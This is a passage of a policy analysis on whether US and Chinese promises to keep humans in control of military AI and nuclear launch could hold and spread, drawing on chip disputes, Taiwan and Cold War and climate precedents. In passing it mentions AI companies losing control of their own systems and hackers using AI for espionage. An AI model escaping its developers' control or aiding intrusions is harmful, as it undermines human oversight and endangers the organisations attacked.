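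For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead and watching for its effects. Autonomy sometimes shows in combat. If an enemy jams a drone swarm's radio and the drones keep choosing new targets, nobody can be approving the strikes. A warship's guns may also fire faster than people could approve each shot. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a government learns of the violation only after the damage. By then it would probably also be too late to save a US-China agreement, because the two countries would already be fighting.

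### Promises that need no checking

But some useful promises don't depend on detection. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government gets 4 when both sides keep humans in control and only 3 when it delegates alone. With those payoffs, the formula above gives a negative threshold, so the promise can hold even if neither side has any chance of catching the other breaking it. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is probably of this kind.

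China's own statements give this view some support. A November 2025 Chinese white paper, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, called for weapons to stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to regime and party security as well as international security. If China's leaders want no weapon to fire without their permission, they have reason to keep humans in control whatever Washington does.

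China's interest in preventing unauthorized launches is good evidence that Xi would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself. It is weaker evidence that he would want officers to examine each target or question a machine's warning, because officers can also act without authorization, and a government that distrusts them might prefer a machine that always obeys.

Each side also has to believe that the other sees the same game, and modest checks can help with that. In the earlier example, Washington thought there was a 42% chance that Beijing would keep control, and it needed that chance to be 50% before it would keep control itself. If American intelligence had a 40% chance of detecting an automated Chinese launch system where one existed, and it looked and found nothing, Washington's estimate would rise to about 55%. A check that missed most violations could therefore reassure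 a government that wanted to cooperate, even though it would be a poor deterrent to cheating.

Governments can also check some promises without inspectors. If Washington promises to warn Beijing when an American company loses control of its software, Beijing will know whether a warning came. It can learn of some incidents from damage to its own networks or from the news, and compare their dates with those of any warnings. Neither side would learn about accidents that the other managed to hide, but those are less likely to cause a misunderstanding between them.

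## What political disputes stand in the way?

Disputes between Washington and Beijing give each government reasons to doubt a promise about human control or to stop discussing it, though they don't rule one out. The sharpest dispute around the Shenzhen summit was over chips. The dispute over Taiwan is the most likely to end military talks, because it has done so before. Talks on AI have so far survived both disputes, but the two sides haven't yet tried to draft a limit on non-nuclear weapons.

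### Chips

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Washington already restricted sales of these chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use them over the internet in, say, a Malaysian data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power.

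That amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading AI companies have trained models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so the threshold is low. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the US government thinks smugglers use those countries to get chips into China.

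China could lose a lot of computing power under the rule. Before it was introduced, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports these figures and adds that the effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rule.

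China's foreign ministry called the U.S. chip export rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit.

China's complaint about chip export controls shows how an unwritten understanding can go wrong. After the May summit in Beijing, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed the controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But Beijing treats new controls as a breach of what the presidents agreed, probably because it understands the trade truce as a general promise not to make things worse. If the Pentagon fielded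 a more autonomous drone next year, Beijing could make the same complaint about human control, and Washington could again reply that the two sides had made no such agreement.

Bessent was leading the AI dialogue with China while his department, the Treasury, helped write the chip restrictions. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced in BIS (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the announcement's wording as a sign that American agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

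Having one person in charge makes it easier to keep a chip dispute from derailing the AI talks, but it also makes it tempting to trade concessions on chips for concessions on AI. Beijing might offer to confirm the Shenzhen promise in return for looser chip rules, then withdraw its confirmation when Washington imposed the next restriction.

China's broader argument is that calling for AI safety is inconsistent with denying China technology. Its officials raised American restrictions in Geneva in 2024, when the Americans wanted to discuss misuse. The argument is strongest when American politicians describe the restrictions as a way to win. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". If Washington sees Chinese progress in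 AI as the danger, Beijing has reason to suspect that any limit proposed for safety is another way to hold China back.

The best reply is that a country can deny its rival technology and still agree with it on limits on how both use what they have. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, and Washington signed several arms treaties with Moscow in the same years. Requiring a person to approve an air campaign takes no advanced chips, so China wouldn't fall further behind by promising it. Beijing's argument is more persuasive against limits on training the most powerful models, which would favour whichever country was ahead when they took effect. It would also apply to some of the checks on chips described earlier, because Beijing would probably see American-designed chips that reported on Chinese data centres as another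 export control.

### The American lead

Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was probably "many years behind" on chips, according to TechRadar. CSIS puts the American lead in the most advanced models at "mere months". Both can be right, because a company can build a good model with fewer or older chips, or by training it on a rival model's answers. Three American developers have reported that others have used their models this way.

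A government that thinks it is ahead in AI can discuss its methods without much fear of losing its position, and may learn something in return. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to offer American sceptics, but Chinese officials can read it too, which gives them a reason to say less.

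The lead also makes limits harder to accept. The earlier calculation showed that when each side would gain by breaking a promise, a larger gain means cheating must be much more likely to be exposed for the promise to hold. A government that expects its software to win a fast battle values the freedom to use it more, so it needs much more assurance before giving up that freedom. Bessent has also argued that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. There is some evidence for this concern. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers linked to China had used AI to do most of the work in a spying campaign against 30 organizations.

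But if the US lead is only months long, Washington has less to lose from a limit than it thinks and little time to negotiate as the stronger side. If it waits until China has caught up, China may want different terms.

### Taiwan and the meaning of stability

The US and Chinese governments both use the phrase "strategic stability" for their relationship, but Beijing means more by it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) explains that Americans usually mean a lower risk of war between rivals, while China also means keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting its "core interests". The most important of these interests is Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. China's account of the May summit called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, while the White House fact sheet didn't mention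 it.

Taiwan came up again in Shenzhen, where Xi told Trump to do the right thing and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the newspaper that how the United States handles Taiwan directly affects strategic stability.

The two governments could disagree about when a promise about military AI still applies. Washington would probably see it as a separate safety measure that matters most when relations are bad. Beijing might see it as part of a good relationship, and suspend it if Washington sold Taiwan a large arms package.

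China has called off talks with the United States over Taiwan before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, it cancelled three sets of talks between the two militaries. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Yet four months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing seems to call off meetings to show displeasure, and may refuse to discuss a statement without withdrawing it. A promise about nuclear launch would work without further talks, since neither side has much reason to break it, but a promise about "major military actions" would require regular meetings just to agree on what the phrase means.

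Taiwan is also where autonomous weapons would be most useful. In 2023 the Pentagon began a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years and so offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. China would almost certainly jam radio links in a war over the island, leaving drones that need a person's approval for every strike unable to attack. Many in Washington would think a strict limit on battlefield autonomy weakened Taiwan's defence, and would be suspicious if Beijing were keen on it.

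### Calls that went unanswered

Washington and Beijing have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The links work, but China has often chosen not to talk during a crisis.

| Crisis | What Washington tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin | Jiang took the call about a week later |
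| April 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan island | The US ambassador phoned Chinese officials | Nobody answered for hours, and China held the crew for 11 days |
| February 2023: an American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart | China refused |

One reason is that Chinese officials don't speak until their top leaders have decided what to say. Another is that Beijing has seen crisis channels as encouraging risky behaviour. American officials have said that their Chinese counterparts compared hotlines to seat belts that encourage people to speed. American ships and aircraft often patrol close to China, which objects to the patrols. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships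 and aircraft to stay away.

A made-up example shows when this argument holds. Suppose the United States flies 1,000 patrols a year near China, one in 500 leads to a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. Fighting would then break out once every five years on average. A hotline that halves the chance of a collision leading to fighting would reduce this to once every ten years. But if American commanders feel safer and double the number of patrols, the rate returns to once every five years, and China has twice as many patrols off its coast.

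There is little evidence that American commanders behave this way. They kept patrolling in 2022 and 2023 while several military channels were closed, so their decisions don't seem to depend much on whether Beijing will answer a call. Beijing's worry might apply better to the new channel for AI incidents, since a government that can quickly explain away a runaway program has slightly less reason to prevent one.

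China's objection to hotlines doesn't apply to human control, which adds a step before an attack and does nothing to make risky patrols safer. China could therefore consistently support a promise of human control while distrusting a hotline. Its view of hotlines may also be changing. The two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, and in Shenzhen Xi proposed a crisis mechanism for the United States, China and Russia, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Only a crisis will show whether China would use either one.

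### The end of New START, and Russia

A promise about AI in nuclear command would fit most easily into a wider nuclear agreement, but few of those are left. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to extending the treaty. It also reports that a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement in May, even though the chair had cut the draft to that treaty's most basic principles.

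Trump wants a new nuclear treaty that includes China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the idea "unreasonable and unrealistic", according to the Washington Examiner's *China dismisses Trump hopes of trilateral denuclearization talks with Russia*. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Beijing says Washington and Moscow should make deep cuts first.

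A commitment to human control, like the one made in Lima, avoids this argument because it doesn't limit the number of weapons. Just before the May summit, Chatham House expected the presidents not to discuss the size of their arsenals, but thought they could make progress by comparing their views of the risk that AI could cause nuclear escalation (*Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal*, 2026).

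The imbalance still affects how safe China would feel keeping the promise. Trump's planned missile defence system, Golden Dome, could add to Chinese fears that an American attack would destroy most of China's missiles and the defences would stop the rest. A country with that fear has reason to launch quickly after a warning, when its leaders have the least time to question their software's output.

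Russia makes the promise harder to sustain because both countries also have to worry about Moscow. In the stag hunt described earlier, Washington would keep humans in control if it thought there was at least a 50% chance that Beijing would too. If Russia automating its launches would leave Washington just as exposed, it needs at least a 50% chance that both Beijing and Moscow keep humans in control. If it is 70% sure of each, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that both do is 70% of 70%, or 49%. Being 70% sure is therefore enough with one rival but not with two. Russia also inherited the partly automated Dead Hand system, so Washington may be less than 70% sure of Moscow.

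A promise that included Moscow would help with this, and the three presidents met in Shenzhen. They "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the White House statement. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France had used the same words in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), issued on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days President Putin put its nuclear forces on heightened alert.

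Joint statements about nuclear weapons have a poor record, but a promise of human control is easier to keep because leaders have their own reasons to want the final say. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said in the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

### Two presidents and a new Congress

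The Shenzhen promise depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi at the start of their meeting that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office. Because the promise is not in writing, his successor could reasonably say there was nothing to keep.

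American policy towards China can also change quickly while Trump is in office. In January 2026 his administration eased its review of licences for selling some advanced chips to China, and in November it introduced the rule on rented computing. That month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned amid a scandal and then returned after Trump lobbied the company. Hindustan Times quotes Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, calling Huang's return "a huge victory" for China. None of these decisions concerned weapons, but each could change how much Beijing trusted Washington.

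Most observers expect Xi to win a fourth term at a Communist Party congress in 2027, which gives him a reason to keep relations with Washington calm until then. But he is still purging senior officials, which makes it hard to build working relationships between the two militaries. On 24 November China announced an investigation into a member of the Politburo, the fourth in this round of purges. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, disappeared from public view less than three months after giving a speech that told foreign warships to stay away, and later lost his post.

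The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, and a new Congress takes office in January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls, which would add to the dispute with Beijing. Some Democrats also want tighter control of AI at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA. Congress could therefore become both tougher on China and more sympathetic to limits on AI.

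Congress can do little about the Shenzhen understanding, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and there is no text to vote on. But Congress can write human control into American law without waiting for China. It did something similar for nuclear weapons in the defence act for 2025, declaring that carrying out a president's nuclear orders must require human action. A law that did the same for major military operations would outlast Trump. Chinese officials would also learn more from it than from a television interview.

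### Why the talks have continued

Those who think these disputes are manageable can point to the week after Shenzhen. On 23 and 24 November, officials from both countries held their first farm trade talks under the new US-China Board of Trade, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). On 24 November, China extended a pause in its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. The pause was due to expire three days later, so China could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting it lapse. A subsidiary of a Chinese airline also ordered 50 Boeing jets.

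Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce, but that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further. If he is right, China could end its restraint after the next restriction. Still, that restraint suggests that Beijing cares more about its relationship with Trump than about retaliating for the chip rule.

This is good evidence that the two governments can keep meeting despite their disputes, but weaker evidence about military AI, because both countries earn money from trade in farm goods and aircraft. Liu notes that the Board of Trade seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would leave out AI and military technology. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so it may benefit from the same goodwill, but it would be at risk if the trade truce collapsed.

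The truce expires on 10 January 2027, days after the new Congress takes office. Trump and Xi expect to meet before then, at the December G20 summit in Miami. If the AI dialogue continues past January without a new truce, that will be better evidence that it can survive a serious dispute. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test. Talks between the two countries on military matters stopped in 2022 and 2024 over disputes far short of war.

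## Have earlier agreements between rivals grown into wider rules?

Agreements between rivals have grown into wider rules several times since 1963. In most of those cases, other governments were already working on the rule, and the rivals' agreement removed an obstacle. Some of the most widely adopted rules were poorly kept. Nearly every state has joined the treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it for almost two decades. The Soviet and American navies mostly kept their 1972 agreement on avoiding collisions, but only a few other navies made similar ones.

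### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, popularly misremembered as a "red telephone". During the 1967 Middle East war, the US government used the link to explain that American aircraft were flying to help an American ship under attack, not to join the fighting.

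Within a few years of the US-Soviet hotline, France and Britain set up their own hotlines with Moscow, and India and Pakistan later set up one with each other. Each connected only two governments, so the idea spread without producing a common rule. Lonergan looks to Cold War confidence-building measures for lessons about AI, though she expects the technology and today's politics to bring new problems. If the new channel for AI incidents follows the same path, other pairs of rivals may copy it, but its terms won't apply to anyone else.

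The test ban went further. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered no more than three. So they banned only the tests they could detect from outside a country's borders, since radioactive debris from an atmospheric test drifts abroad.

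More than 100 countries signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty within months. Fallout had frightened people around the world, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954. France and China, which were still developing their arsenals, refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb 14 months later. The superpowers kept testing underground.

The equivalent for AI would be to limit only what a rival can see. As the earlier discussion of verification showed, that would leave out most of how officers use AI systems.

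### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

Ireland began pressing the United Nations in 1958 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution in 1961. Talks then stalled, largely because the United States was considering a nuclear force shared with its European allies, including West Germany, which the Soviet Union would not accept. Once the United States dropped the idea, the two superpowers were able to submit identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons won changes, including firmer promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

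The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest case of rivals anchoring a wider agreement by endorsing it together. The proposal was stuck until the United States and the Soviet Union backed the same text, although they hadn't started it and didn't fully control the final wording. The treaty gave most countries something they wanted, because a government that gave up the bomb could expect its neighbours to do so too, and international inspectors checked civilian reactors. It failed with the countries that felt most threatened. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

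Nuclear weapons also need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to count, while anyone can copy software. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries reactors in exchange for restraint, whereas a US-China promise of human control offers other countries nothing comparable. But the two powers would be accepting the limit themselves, so other governments couldn't complain, as many do about the treaty, that powerful countries had written rules only for weaker ones.

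### Incidents at sea, 1972

In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two countries agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Naval officers met every year to review incidents, mostly out of public view. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the South Korean airliner in 1983. Britain, West Germany, France and others made similar agreements with Moscow in the later 1980s.

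The agreement worked partly because a captain knew at once when the other side broke it. Both countries also had fleets across the world's oceans, so each had crews at risk.

Washington and Beijing tried something similar in November 2014, when they signed two memoranda on military confidence-building measures, one of them with rules for encounters at sea. The White House announced additional sections on air-to-air safety and crisis communications in September 2015. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The rules were much like the US-Soviet ones, but China would rather end the American patrols than make them safer.

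A promise of human control is closer to the Soviet case because both governments have an interest in not letting a machine start a war. But it lacks the quick feedback that captains had, since a crew that sees a drone swerve towards its ship can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision.

### The ban on biological weapons, 1972

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the two superpowers then backed a treaty that Britain had first proposed. The treaty bans germs and toxins held without a peaceful purpose, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers techniques that nobody had invented when it was signed in 1972. But it doesn't provide for routine inspections.

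The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

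Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, the treaty failed partly because, as in the stag hunt, a government that doubted its rival's restraint gave up its own. The treaty spread easily because most countries had no such weapons and lost nothing by joining.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the Cold War case most like a US-China promise on military AI, which would also be broad, easy for most countries to adopt and very hard to check. But a secret germ programme gave Moscow a weapon it thought it might use, while secretly automating nuclear launch would gain Beijing or Washington very little. Secretly automating drones or targeting could gain them more.

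### The climate announcement, 2014

For two decades, the United States and China each used the other as a reason to do less about climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required only developed countries to cut emissions. Washington never ratified it, partly because China had no obligations under it, and Beijing replied that rich countries had caused most of the problem.

In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The White House noted that the two countries produced more than a third of global emissions. A month earlier, the European Union had promised a 40% cut by 2030, but China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate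 change plan* (2014) put the EU's share of emissions at 11%, against 16% for the United States and 29% for China.

In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the two countries committed to seek a deal "applicable to all Parties", and the Paris Agreement followed in December 2015. By that November, more than 160 parties to the UN climate convention had submitted their own climate plans, according to the G20 leaders' communiqué. The submissions don't prove US-China influence, because the UN had asked every country for a plan in 2013. The commitment to a deal for all parties also came from an earlier UN decision, in 2011.

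The wording on how countries divide responsibility is better evidence. The UN climate convention already referred to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which Beijing read as a permanent division between rich and poor countries. In 2014 the US and Chinese presidents added "in light of different national circumstances". China could say that the principle was intact, and the United States could say that a country's duties would grow as it became richer. A UN conference in Lima adopted the phrase a month later, the G20 repeated it, and it is in the Paris Agreement. This is how an agreement between rivals should set a precedent. Other governments copied the two powers' wording into a binding text, and that wording settled a dispute that had blocked progress.

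The two countries also helped the Paris Agreement take effect quickly. It needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of global emissions. The United States and China joined on the same day in September 2016. They were only two of the 55 countries, but by the UN's figures they produced about 38% of emissions, more than two-thirds of the required share. The agreement came into force two months later. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) called their leadership "a major contributor" to Paris. The White House had an obvious interest in saying so, but the wording and the speed support a modest version of the claim.

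In the same document, the two governments also extended their cooperation to new subjects, promising to work for global deals that year on cooling gases and aviation emissions. Other countries agreed to both in October. Of all these cases, this is the best example of a channel that took on new problems. Cooperation worked less well afterwards. China had said it expected to join the aviation scheme early, but it stayed out of the voluntary phase that began in 2021.

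Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and no other country followed. He took the country out again in January 2026. The agreement survived losing one of its two main sponsors because nearly every other country had already joined. The Shenzhen understanding has no members besides the United States and China to carry it on if one of them leaves.

Limits on military AI differ from emissions cuts in what a country gives up and what outsiders can check. Cutting emissions can bring cleaner air and new industries, and outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use. A general who gives up autonomy might lose a battle, and outsiders can't measure how much autonomy a military uses. But countries could still choose their own commitments, as they do on climate. Each government could publish a list of the military decisions it reserves for people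 and revise it every few years. The lists would differ and some would be weak, but any country could join without first agreeing on a definition of human control.

### The pledge against commercial hacking, 2015

In the early 2010s, American officials accused China of hacking on an enormous scale to steal trade secrets. In 2014, the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers. By the summer of 2015, just before Xi's first state visit to Washington, the Obama administration appeared ready to impose sanctions on senior Chinese officials and state companies. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*.

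On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same sentence as the American fact sheet, apart from the order of the countries' names. The two governments also set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue. That is much more than they have published about military AI.

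The 2015 US-China pledge against commercial cyber theft spread quickly. China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, then with Australia and Canada. On 16 November, 52 days after the Washington announcement, the G20 leaders affirmed that no country should conduct or support such theft. They repeated almost all the US-China language about trade secrets and competitive advantage, but replaced a commitment about what the two governments "will" not do with a statement about what countries "should" not do. They also dropped the word "knowingly", which made their version stricter in that respect, at least on paper.

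The White House (2015) presented the G20 text as building on the agreement with Xi. Obama said the norms were "drafted by the United States", according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. So the rule was American, and it spread faster because the country most often accused of breaking it had already accepted it.

### Did the pledge reduce hacking?

FireEye, an American security company, studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 onward, 182 on American networks and 80 in other countries. FireEye's monthly figures fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security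 executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

However, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) shows that the fall in hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to Xi's military reforms, his campaign against officials who used state resources for their own ends, public exposure of the hackers, and American indictments and threats of sanctions. It also saw a further drop before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

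*Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, gives the president more credit and argues that Xi could more easily control a smaller number of professional spies. Some later evidence also suggests the pledge worked. According to Lawfare, FireEye analysts found that hacking of Western companies doing genetic research fell sharply after September 2015, although China's five-year plan had made the field a priority. If China had simply lost interest in stealing technology, genetic research is one of the last fields where hacking should have declined.

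The hackers may also have shifted to other targets or become harder to detect. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a finding by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye could see only what its customers and sensors revealed, so hackers who became more skilful would have appeared less active.

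The pledge probably confirmed a change that was already under way and strengthened it for a time, which is still useful. A promise of human control over nuclear weapons also mostly confirms what both governments already do, and officials who want to keep that practice can cite it.

### Why the pledge faded

In 2018 it was hard to tell whether China was still complying. In April CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found fairly little evidence of blatant breaches, and suggested that the word "knowingly" had encouraged Beijing to distance itself from its hackers so that it could deny involvement. In July James Lewis, of the think tank CSIS, said most people thought the agreement was holding, but *CSIS' Lewis* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that the trade war could break it. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, said China was "well beyond the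 bounds" of the agreement, though Reuters noted that he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Bloomberg reported that he dated the erosion to the previous year.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win credit for a shift it had already planned from noisy military hackers to more skilled ones in its civilian spy agency. Or it may have stopped complying because Trump's tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain. Both could be true. The increase in hacking elsewhere suggests that China was restraining itself towards Washington in particular, and that this restraint depended on their relationship.

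The earlier calculation about cheating shows why the trade war could matter. In one example, an 11% chance of being caught each year was enough to deter cheating. Suppose a trade war has already taken away half the benefits of good relations, whether the government cheats or not. The government then has half as much to lose if it is caught, so the yearly chance of being caught has to be 22% to deter cheating. A trade war could therefore weaken the pledge even if China became no more dishonest.

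The same thing could happen to a promise about battlefield AI. If Washington restricts chips whatever Beijing does, the threat of worse relations does less to deter Beijing.

The wider norm did no better. G20 leaders adopted the pledge's wording within seven weeks, but without the threat of sanctions that had produced it. *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, a later briefing paper for G20 leaders, concluded that the threat from such espionage was greater than ever and that several countries were industrializing their efforts.

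### Conditions that recur

Four conditions recur in these cases: the rivals share an interest in the limit, each can see when the other breaks it, other countries gain something by joining, and officials keep meeting after the leaders' talks end. The table gives a rough judgment of each.

| Agreement | Shared interest | Breach visible | Gain for others | Regular meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
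| Hotline, 1963 | Strong | Yes | Small | Few | Copied by other pairs, still in use |
| Test ban, 1963 | Strong | Yes | Less fallout | Few | Over 100 signatories within months, mostly kept |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Strong | Partly | Large | Yes | Nearly universal, with four states outside it |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Strong | Yes | Small | Yes | Kept, copied by a few navies |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Weak in Moscow | No | Some | Few | Nearly universal, secretly broken |
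| Climate, 2014 | Moderate | Partly | Large | Yes, until 2017 | Led into Paris, survived American exit |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Weak in Beijing | Partly | Some | Yes, at first | Adopted by the G20, then eroded |

Governments seem to keep an agreement when they share an interest in it and can see breaches, while how far it spreads depends on what other countries gain or lose from it. Regular meetings help but can't replace these conditions. The United States and China held cyber talks in December 2015 and June 2016 and had a working hotline by August 2016, but their cyber pledge still eroded within about two years.

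By these standards, a promise about nuclear launch should be easy to keep, but few other states have launch decisions to make. A rule about major military action would matter to many more governments but would be harder for them to keep.

### Private companies and fast change

In the Cold War cases, governments owned the bombs, the warships and most of the laboratories, so a leader who made a promise could usually order people to keep it. But private companies develop the most advanced AI, and some have lost control of their own systems. An agreement between presidents could cover a company's models only if each government could make its companies comply. The word "knowingly" in the 2015 pledge was an early sign of this difficulty, because it left room for hackers whom Beijing could say it did not direct.

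The difference matters less for military use. A company may build the model, but an officer decides whether to connect it to a weapon, and a president can forbid it. The US and Chinese leaders can therefore keep a promise about their own armed forces, which is a good reason to start with military AI. Companies could still undermine that promise if a software update changed how a system works without officers noticing.

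Much of the public evidence about compliance with the cyber agreement came from private companies such as FireEye, whose hacked customers let them examine the damage. Nobody can provide similar evidence about military AI, because no security company has access to a Chinese or American targeting cell, and a company that sold software to one would be ordered not to discuss it.

The other difference is that AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did. Seven years passed between the Irish resolution and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a nuclear explosion was much the same throughout. If negotiators took seven years to define an autonomous weapon, the definition would probably describe weapons that armies had already replaced. The biological weapons treaty shows that broad wording can survive new technology, and the annual naval meetings show how officials can adjust practice without rewriting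 a text. A rule about who decides also stays useful longer than a rule about machines, because "a person must order the attack" means much the same whatever software the person uses. But how much the person relies on that software would change quickly.

### Agreements that went nowhere

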